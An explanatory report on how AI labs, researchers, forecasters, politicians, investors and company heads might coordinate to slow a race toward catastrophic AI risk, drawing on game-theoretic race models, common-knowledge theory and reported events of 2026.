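# Coordination among AI researchers, forecasters, politicians, investors and company heads to reduce catastrophic AI risk

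## Who would have to cooperate, and on what

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who run, work in, fund or study these labs think advanced AI carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, both say publicly that development needs limits. In September 2026, the four biggest labs called for a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Several of their leaders repeated the call on 30 November.

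According to Actualno's Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as its latest appeal.

The puzzle can arise without anyone lying, though self-interest may well be part of it. Cynics say the companies do not mean what they say. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". The charge is that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small firms cannot.

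### Why sincere people might still race

Suppose one lab delays its next training run by six weeks. If its rivals do the same, the labs keep their relative positions and all have six more weeks for safety work. If the rivals carry on, the lab falls behind, and a rival still produces an equally dangerous model on the original date. Company heads therefore have little reason to delay if they expect their rivals to carry on, and may see a chance to pull ahead if they expect their rivals to delay.

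Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if everyone held back, but each actor has a reason not to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) collects the classic work on it. Thomas Schelling showed that as the number of actors grows, each one's restraint achieves less, while the temptation to defect stays the same. Robyn Dawes stressed that such problems persist even when everybody fully understands the harm, which is why a lab head can sincerely warn about AI and still go ahead with the next training run. Elinor Ostrom found that some communities did manage shared resources well, mostly small groups with clear boundaries, a way to monitor each other, and penalties that rose with the severity of the offence.

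Dasdan goes further and, using an index created for the paper, rates AI as orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. That rating deserves little weight because it comes from a preliminary, single-author working paper written with AI assistance, but the older results are standard. The frontier labs look half promising by Ostrom's list, since there are few of them, but they mostly lack a way to check on one another and any penalty for cheating.

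*Racing* means developing capabilities as fast as possible because rivals do, even if that makes AI somewhat less safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists an AI race as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, and describes it as competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely even though this is in nobody's interest. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Under the pacing described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

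Restraint is *unilateral* when one actor slows down or gives something up without assurance that rivals will follow, and *coordinated* when several actors do so on the understanding that the others will too. Anthropic's decision to delay the start of its next big training run from November 2026 to January 2027 is unilateral, since no rival promised anything in return.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In its full form, no human takes part. Amodei thinks a partial form is starting to happen across the industry and has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. Actualno notes that the full form is not yet possible. The loop matters for coordination because it could leave less time to reach agreements, and because the first lab to get it running might turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close.

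### Six groups and what each controls

**AI researchers** control labour that every frontier model has so far required. They can refuse particular work, leave, or speak up together. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge.

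Job candidates can also influence AI companies through their choice of employer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become interested in the practice "almost without fail", but gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to look like a good fit, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

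Researchers could give up pay, shares and work they may love. One Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning. But a company can replace one person, so researchers who want their refusal to count need colleagues at the other labs to refuse as well. Those colleagues do not all agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays interviews in which some staff want all new training halted, while others trust that humans will always be able to keep models under control. A walkout may also be becoming less effective, because it would stop less of the research as AI models do more of it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies.

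**Alignment researchers** work on making AI systems do what people intend. Many work in the same buildings as the first group, and people move between the two. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has shifted dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Alignment researchers control the safety methods, so they would determine how the extra time from a slowdown could be used. Amodei thinks there was no good use for that time in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people, but that an extra year or two now, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. The case for pacing relies heavily on this judgement about research nobody has done yet.

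These researchers could publish safety techniques for rivals to use, giving up the edge their employer gets from keeping them private. They could also decline to endorse a model they have doubts about. In return, they need time and access to the strongest systems. For specialists outside the labs, such as the evaluation group METR, the difficulty is getting access. The current proposal is the *embedded evaluator*, an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives the practical details, including the office, badge and company laptop.

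**Forecasters** estimate when AI will reach a given capability and how likely various disasters are. They have no veto, but they can supply the shared estimate that a coordinated slowdown needs. Labs that promise to stop at a danger threshold must agree on where it is and how far they are from it.

OpenAI's current proposal shows why forecasters need data that only company heads can release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. To set the thresholds, the company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But according to Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses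 the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot check the company's figures because they come from its internal code. Forecasters would have to make the modest sacrifice of dropping some favourite definitions and saying in advance which results would change the estimate.

**Politicians** can forbid a training run or a release, restrict chip exports, and let competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise prohibit. They would have to give up some speed in the contest with China, and ABC News reports that the White House does not want to lose the American lead. Congress may be becoming more willing to act. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections, together with public worry, have made a safety law more likely. To write a workable limit, legislators need researchers to build tools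 for verifying compliance, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say the world still lacks, and labs to report what their unreleased models can do.

**Investors** supply the large sums that frontier labs need. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, which UA.News calls the largest such offering in history. Investors have the most leverage before they invest. A private backer can make funding conditional on an outside audit, for example, whereas somebody who buys listed shares can only vote them or sell. Investors could give up some return, either by accepting slower growth or by declining to fund a lab that cuts corners. If only one investor declines, another may take the deal. To act together, they would need comparable facts about how safely each lab works, but today they have mostly the labs' own descriptions. Anthropic repeatedly warned prospective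 shareholders that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

**Company heads** decide when to start a training run, what to release, and how many people work on safety, so pressure from the other five groups takes effect largely through them. They could give up revenue and part of their lead. Both would be significant sacrifices when US labs, as Amodei puts it, "are rarely more than a few months apart". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that self-policing leaves release decisions to people with "enormous financial conflicts of interest". The objection applies even to honest executives, because they still have to judge whether a system is dangerous when they stand to lose by finding that it is.

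Company heads most need to know what safety standards their rivals keep. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs keep comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Leading by example can partly substitute for this knowledge. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and the market pushes others to copy it. He admits that the example has more influence when it comes from a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks that even Anthropic's best practice falls far short of what is necessary.

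### Formal governance and the other kinds of coordination

*Formal governance* covers statutes, the regulators who apply them, and treaties between states. A court or an agency can punish a company that disobeys, and a treaty binds the governments that ratify it. The remaining kinds of coordination work without that backing:

- norms, or shared expectations about what a responsible lab does
- mutual promises between companies
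- professional refusal, where researchers decline to do certain work
- disclosure of risks, incidents and test results
- conditions that investors attach to funding

Someone who breaks with these may lose reputation, staff or money, or nothing at all. These include *voluntary commitments*, which are public promises that no court or regulator enforces as such, even when a government hosts the signing. One example is the AI safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Semafor called it "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

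The main reason to pursue the weaker kind is speed. A promise between lab heads, or a refusal by a few hundred engineers, could take effect in a week. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In the past four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big labs. Treaties are even slower than legislation, and the provisions that would matter most are the hardest to get. According to ABC News' summary, Amodei considers a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by an international duty to test models before release, and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

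But informal coordination cannot bind a company that declines to join, and one such company can be enough to restart a race, so Amodei wants the rules written into law. OpenAI's essay relies on standards the labs would agree on among themselves. Diario TI points out that the essay names no one to verify compliance and specifies no consequences for violations.

Voluntary steps and laws can also support each other. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators voluntarily in September, the White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry, and Amodei now wants Congress to require them. He also wants a law that makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is meanwhile trying out a 14-day wait on itself, during which its staff may use the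 new model for safety research. A trial like that lets legislators see how a wait works in practice. A law that forces every lab to disclose the same facts can in turn support voluntary promises, since a lab can keep its promise more easily when it sees others keeping theirs. The risk is that politicians who would rather not legislate can cite the voluntary steps as a reason to wait.

As of early December 2026, no new law has followed the September appeals, and the labs are still developing and releasing models, though Anthropic has put off its next large training run. On 3 December the White House and the accord's signatories set their first deadlines. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

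## How recognising the stakes changes the choice to race

Fear of a catastrophe may give lab heads a reason to slow down, depending on how bad they think the catastrophe would be compared with what they gain by racing, and on what they expect their rivals to do. A made-up example with two labs shows how.

### An invented example with two labs

Two labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, either to pace or to race. If both pace, each gains 5 units of whatever it values, such as profit and influence. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other gains 0. If both race, each gains 2. Each racing lab also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which each lab counts as a loss of L units. One racing lab therefore reduces each lab's average payoff by 0.1L, and two reduce it by 0.2L. The numbers are invented to show the logic and are not estimates for real companies.

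| What one lab can expect | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any L | 5 | 6 − 0.1L | 0 − 0.1L | 2 − 0.2L | depends on L |
| L = 5 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 1 | race |
| L = 15 | 5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1 | do as the rival does |
| L = 25 | 5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −3 | pace |

If the rival paces, racing gains one unit (6 instead of 5) and adds 0.1L in risk, so it is the better choice as long as L is below 10. If the rival races, racing gains two units (2 instead of 0) for the same added risk, so it is the better choice as long as L is below 20.

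When L is below 10, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that raises its L from 2 to 8, because it now takes the danger four times as seriously, still races.

When L is between 10 and 20, each lab does best by copying its rival. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can bring down a stag only together. At L = 15, racing alone is worth 4.5 and pacing together is worth 5, so neither lab wants to race if its rival paces. Each lab does fear pacing while its rival races.

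Above 20, a lab paces even if it is sure its rival will race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find the same order in a much richer model. As risk rises, at first only racing can last, then either racing or pacing can, and finally only pacing can.

In the middle range, a lab needs some trust in its rival to pace. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival pacing. Racing then gains the lab 2 − p extra units on average and loses it 0.1L, so the lab paces only if p is greater than 2 − 0.1L. That means p must be above 0.8 at L = 12, above 0.5 at L = 15, and above 0.2 at L = 18. So a lab that takes the danger more seriously needs less trust, even while it still needs some.

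L matters only relative to the prize. If AI became twice as lucrative, so that every gain in the example doubled, the thresholds would double to 20 and 40, and two labs at L = 15 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Growing alarm may therefore not slow anyone down if expected profits grow just as fast.

The example also assumes that a lab loses more by falling behind than it gains by pulling ahead. Suppose instead that racing alone brought 8 units. For L between 20 and 30, a lab would then race if its rival paced and pace if its rival raced, so trusting the rival to pace would make it *more* likely to race. Trust helps only if the real race looks more like a stag hunt than like this second case.

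### Why private worry is not enough

Suppose both labs put L at 15, so each would pace if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to pace. But each sees only a 40% chance that the other is this worried, and expects a less worried rival to race. Both therefore race, and each gets −1 when it could have had 5.

Now suppose a mutual friend tells each head in confidence that the other also puts L at 15. They may still race, even though each now knows the other is worried. As far as the head of lab A can tell, the head of lab B has heard nothing about A, still gives A a 40% chance of being worried, and will race. If the friend then tells A that B has heard, A still has to wonder whether B knows that A has heard about B. Each further private message settles one doubt of this kind but leaves another about what the other head knows.

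The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact *mutual knowledge* when everyone in a group knows it. It becomes *common knowledge* when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In its example, each student in a class knows the teacher will be late but may think nobody else does. Once one student says so aloud, the fact is common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

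Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store. To meet, each has to go where the other expects to be looked for. David Lewis built a theory of social conventions on this kind of reasoning in 1969, and Robert Aumann gave an influential mathematical definition of common knowledge in 1976. People cannot think through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows", but Lewis argued that they don't have to, because the whole chain follows from something that everyone can see everyone else seeing. He later regretted the word "knowledge", since a belief shared in this way can be false. For example, if AI labs all wrongly believed that everyone was determined to race, they would keep racing, which would seem to confirm the belief.

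In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) distinguishes this problem from free riding, where people would rather let others do the work. His example is a march that millions of people want to join, but only if a million others come. The march may not happen even though nobody is shirking. In the two-lab example, the problem is free riding when L is below 10 and coordination when L is between 10 and 20. Public statements help much more with the coordination problem.

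The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Chwe in which four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three take part. If they stand in a square and each knows only whether the two neighbours are willing, everyone knows that three people are willing, which is enough. But nobody revolts, because no one can rule out that a neighbour is unsure about the person on that neighbour's other side. If three of the four know that one another are willing, and know that they all know it, those three revolt. By the same logic, three lab heads who talk in one room can coordinate in a way that private calls between pairs of them would not allow.

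Public events can create this kind of knowledge on a large scale. Chwe recounts Gerry Mackie's research on footbinding in China, which had lasted over a thousand years but collapsed within a generation once families joined societies that opposed it. Members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Besides spreading information, the promise about sons gave daughters with unbound feet someone to marry, which made it less risky for a family to go first. Chwe also describes a study in a Mexican village where a radio drama against domestic violence changed attitudes when it was played over the village loudspeaker but had no significant effect on people who heard it alone at home. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports a similar pattern in the laboratory, where more people took a risk on a partner when the two had common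 knowledge.

After the appeals of September 2026, no AI lab head could reasonably think that he was the only one who wanted a slower pace. John Schulman had cited this kind of effect as a reason for signing the employees' statement in July.

But even if it is common knowledge that everyone is worried, labs may still race. At L = 15, two labs that know everything about each other can both end up racing, because a lab that expects its rival to race gets −1 by racing too and −1.5 by pacing alone. Chwe's model avoids this problem by assuming that people settle on the outcome with the most participation. Public promises do not fully solve the problem. A lab that intends to race gets 4.5 if its rival paces and −1 if its rival races, so it gains by promising restraint if the rival believes it. A promise will not raise p by much unless rivals can check whether the lab keeps it.

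### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out what makes competing AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their starting point is the comparison made above, in which a company cooperates if it expects more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Five things then help:

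- high trust that the other will cooperate
- large shared gains if both do
- low exposure, meaning a small loss if only one does
- low advantage from defecting while the other cooperates
- large shared losses if both defect

Each one corresponds to a number in the invented example. The table starts from L = 15, where a lab needs more than 50% trust, and changes one payoff at a time by half a unit.

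| Condition | Where it appears in the example | Half-unit change | Trust needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | p, the chance that the rival paces | none | above 50% |
| Shared gains | 5 each if both pace | 5 becomes 5.5 | above 33% |
| Low exposure | 0 for pacing alone | 0 becomes 0.5 | any at all |
| Low advantage | 6 for racing alone | 6 becomes 5.5 | above 33% |
| Shared losses | 2 each if both race | 2 becomes 1.5 | any at all |

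In this example, protecting the lab that might be left pacing alone helps more than increasing the reward for pacing together. A lab in a stag hunt races out of fear, and that fear goes away once pacing alone is no worse than racing together. A bigger reward makes pacing more attractive, but the lab still risks losing out if the other one races. Anyone designing an agreement between labs might therefore start by asking what happens to a company that keeps its word when another doesn't. Customers or governments could favour that company, for instance.

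Taking the danger more seriously changes several of these conditions and makes one of them worse. A higher L makes racing less attractive, but it also makes pacing alone more painful, because the careful lab still bears the risk its rival creates. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company that sees little danger has more to gain from defecting, which gives cautious companies less reason to trust it and more to fear if it gets ahead. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, as they are now, because a small burst of speed can then change who is in front.

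Trust and payoffs also influence each other. A company that shows it is willing to cooperate gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and one that shows distrust can set off a spiral of distrust. Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, more openness to outsiders, rewards for high standards, and correcting false beliefs, including the belief that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. They argue that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that fixes the dilemma would also fix the stag hunt, but not every change that fixes the stag hunt would fix the dilemma.

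This paper is theoretical and simplifies a lot. Real companies can be careful to different degrees, cut corners without meaning to, and disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. The paper also assumes that being first is valuable, but notes that this may be wrong, since latecomers in many markets do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. If that were true of AI, the 6 in the example would be too high and pacing would be easier than it looks.

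### Do only a few people need to agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, an April post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2026) asks why coordination is supposed to be so hard. She points out that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all seem trapped in the race while warning of a huge and imminent danger. She questions whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four sat down and decided on one. In her view, they are rich, powerful and clever enough to win over the other people they need and to work out how to check on one another. One of those other people is the leader of China, but she sees no sign that anyone has established that he won't talk, can't be reasoned with, or wants nothing the others could offer. She doubts that the four are trying as hard as they could.

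The small number of people helps. If the invented example has five people, and one racer is enough to spoil things for everybody, then at L = 15 each person needs to be more than 50% confident that all four others will pace. If the four decide independently, that means about 84% confidence in each. With twenty others, it would be nearly 97%. Five people who can meet also don't have to decide independently, which improves the odds further.

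The weak point is the number of people who need to agree. Readers who replied to the copy of *An easy coordination problem* on the forum site GreaterWrong argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their power only as long as their companies make progress, and that Musk depends on investors who expect growth. Another reply was that company heads have less control over their companies than they like people to think. These are opinions from a comment thread, with little evidence behind them. If they are right, a head who paused might lose the job to someone who wouldn't, and the people who need to agree include boards, large investors and senior staff. One commenter added that Musk already tried a deal with Altman, which might make him reluctant to try another.

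Events since April support part of Grace's case. The September appeals showed that the heads of the biggest labs can say the same thing at the same time. But by early December they had still not agreed on a mutual pause, so getting them to talk was evidently not the only difficulty.

A second post by Grace, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), argues more convincingly that the existence of a race does not show that racing is good for the racers, even selfishly. She compares the labs to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The invented example supports her argument. Two racing labs look the same from outside whether L is 5, in which case they are doing the best they can, or 15, in which case they are stuck. They would look the same even at L = 25 if both had misjudged the danger. So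 the race itself does not prove that coordination is hopeless.

### How recognition can fail

**Labs disagree about the danger.** Suppose lab A puts L at 15 and lab B puts it at 8. B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too despite its greater worry. A would pace anyway only if it put L above 20, and B would still add its 10 points of risk. The same thing happens if the labs agree on how bad a disaster would be but not on how likely it is, because a lab that thinks each racer adds 5 points of risk instead of 10 behaves as though L were half as large.

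Publishing estimates of the probability of disaster is unlikely to be enough to bring them together. Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge. The heads of AI labs and their critics have disagreed in public for years, so at least one of those conditions does not hold. The labs would also need to share the evidence behind their estimates and agree on what would change their minds.

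**Each lab thinks it would be the safest winner.** This "better us than them" belief can turn fear of disaster into a reason to race. Suppose lab A expects lab B to race and thinks B's racing adds 10 points of risk. A thinks its own racing would add only 5 points, and would also take 5 off B's share by making B less likely to get there first. A then expects a total risk of 10 points whether it races or not, so however large L is, it prefers racing, which gains it 2 units, to pacing, which gains it 0. If A thinks it would take 7 points off B's share, it expects racing to lower the total risk to 8 points, and the more it fears a disaster, the more it wants to race.

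Askell and colleagues note that a company could release a system it considers worse than having no system if it thought a rival's would be even worse. A reply in the GreaterWrong thread describes an extreme hypothetical in which Anthropic believes a superintelligence built by xAI would almost certainly be misaligned, meaning it would not do what people intend. Anthropic might then feel it had to win even if its own system had a 50% chance of being misaligned.

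The belief could be true of one lab but not of every lab that holds it, and if both labs in the example act on it, they create the full 20 points of risk. A lab also needs to know a good deal about its rivals' safety standards to rank itself above them, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't. Even a lab that really is the safest has an argument only for racing against someone who would race anyway, not for rejecting a joint slowdown that its rivals would keep to.

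A company that cares only about profit counts only its own loss from a disaster, which cannot exceed everything it has and might earn. If that comes to 8 units, L is 8, and the company races however well it understands the danger. Suppose a disaster would also cost the rest of the world 1,000 units. By racing against a pacing rival, the company improves its own position from 5 to 5.2 and imposes an expected loss of 100 on everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also gave weight to society's losses.

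Askell and colleagues do not think that real companies care only about profit. They often assume it to study a bad case, and they warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so. The people who run frontier labs would presumably die in an extinction with everyone else, and many of them say they care about more than money. They can set L far above anything their company could lose, but they would then be asking shareholders to give up profits to avoid a loss that does not appear in the company's accounts.

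## What models of races between labs predict

In the two-lab example, each lab chooses only once and cannot react to its rival. Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models, in which labs decide how much safety to give up for speed, or change pace as they watch each other. These models help show what would make it easier for labs to slow down together, though none is a forecast of what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

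### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

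A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a chance ε of ruining its own success. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. As long as s is below 1, doubling either the number of teams n or the enmity e halves the safety level.

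The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results for μ = 2, which means a team's capability can matter up to twice as much as its precautions. The percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not estimates for real labs.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
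|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

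The danger also rises from left to right, as the teams learn more about capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the most capable team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. A leader with a rival right behind it therefore takes almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this added danger an information hazard, though they find that full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

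This result depends on the strong assumption that the side with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win some of the time. Information then leads rivals who discover they are far apart to compete less, and rivals who discover they are close to cut corners. Unless small leads nearly decide the race, the first effect tends to be larger, and public information is often safer than private. The frontier labs are close together, which is the dangerous case, but nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would decide the race.

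### Two firms and a rising safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the yearly risk is either constant or grows with the distance from the threshold. After a pause begins, the risk continues until the threshold catches up with the models that already exist. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

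A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β a year.

To find when pacing together beats racing together, we can assume that both firms start exactly on the safety line, that the risk above it is a constant λ a year, and that the firms discount future profits at a rate r.

- If both race, profits grow at α − β but can end at any time, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).
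- If both pace, they rise with the safety line at speed g. Profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk, and each dollar is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If safety advances half as fast as full-speed research (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, pacing is at least as good once λ, the risk from racing, reaches 2% a year.

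At that same level, pacing together also becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because it doesn't get the β it would gain if its rival slowed too. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this upper limit is 5% a year. Below 2% only racing is an equilibrium, between 2% and 5% both are, and above 5% racing without end no longer is.

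The middle range resembles the stag hunt in the two-lab example. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh analyze, the firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, then starts racing again because the rival hasn't slowed. This lowers the firm's value by about 1.5% compared with racing from the start. A firm that cares only about profit won't accept even that small loss unless it sees some chance that the rival will slow down too.

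A threat can keep firms pacing once they have started. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race from then on. This works only if both firms find pacing together at least as good as racing together at every later stage, and each believes the other would go back to racing.

The longer labs put off an agreement, the less they may want one. If the firms are already far above the safety line, pausing means giving up years of growth while their existing models remain dangerous. With the discount rate of 8% and risk of 3% a year used above, both firms would wait up to about 3.4 years for safety to catch up. If the wait were longer, they would race, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had started at the line.

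Faster safety research helps because firms that move with the safety line give up less growth. Patience also helps if risk rises the further firms go past that line, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

As in the two-lab example, a more lucrative race raises the thresholds. If α, β and r were all ten times higher, the firms would prefer pacing only once the risk reached 20% a year. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate these rates for real labs, so the model can't be used to tell which of the three regions OpenAI and Anthropic are in.

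*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, concludes that even an enormous loss from a catastrophe does not slow deployment. In its model, the loss enters every player's payoff equally, so it cancels out when they decide when to deploy. That conclusion is plausible if a lab that waits merely lets its rival create the same risk, but less so if waiting lowers the risk, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where time lets safety catch up.

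### Why it matters what rivals can see

Labs use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm that has promised to pace itself can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that it keeps for as long as both survive.

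Their formulas give the longest delay at which two firms will still pace. The table uses the same values as before (α = 0.10, β = 0.06, g = 0.5, r = 8%).

| Yearly risk above the safety line | What can last if rivals see everything at once | Longest delay at which joint pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | racing | none |
| 2.1% | racing or pacing | about 7 months |
| 2.2% | racing or pacing | about 14 months |
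| 3% | racing or pacing | over 6 years |
| 6% | pacing | any |

In this example, secrecy is most harmful when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing. But if every rate were ten times higher, including a risk of 30% a year instead of 3%, the six years would shrink to under eight months. Even short delays might therefore undermine an agreement in a fast and very profitable race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who tracks unreleased models could shorten the delay, which would help even a lab that cares only about profit.

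*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If the firms see each other's actions very poorly, both may carry on forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm has little reason to stop if its rival will find out too late to stop as well. With good enough monitoring, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

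These findings are compatible with the information hazard in *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models give competitors different information and different ways to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are but choose only once, so they can only use the information to work out how much safety they need to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can adjust if it isn't. Publishing a ranking of labs' unreleased models could therefore make the race worse if no agreement is in place, but the same facts could make an agreement possible. An evaluator could also confirm that a lab has kept within a limit without revealing how far ahead or behind it is.

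### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. The model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

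Danger comes both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones. Safety research reduces both dangers, and in the main scenario a year of it cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two-thirds. Each lab wants to survive, to arrive early, and to win a commercial prize. A lab with a one-year head start over a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning that prize.

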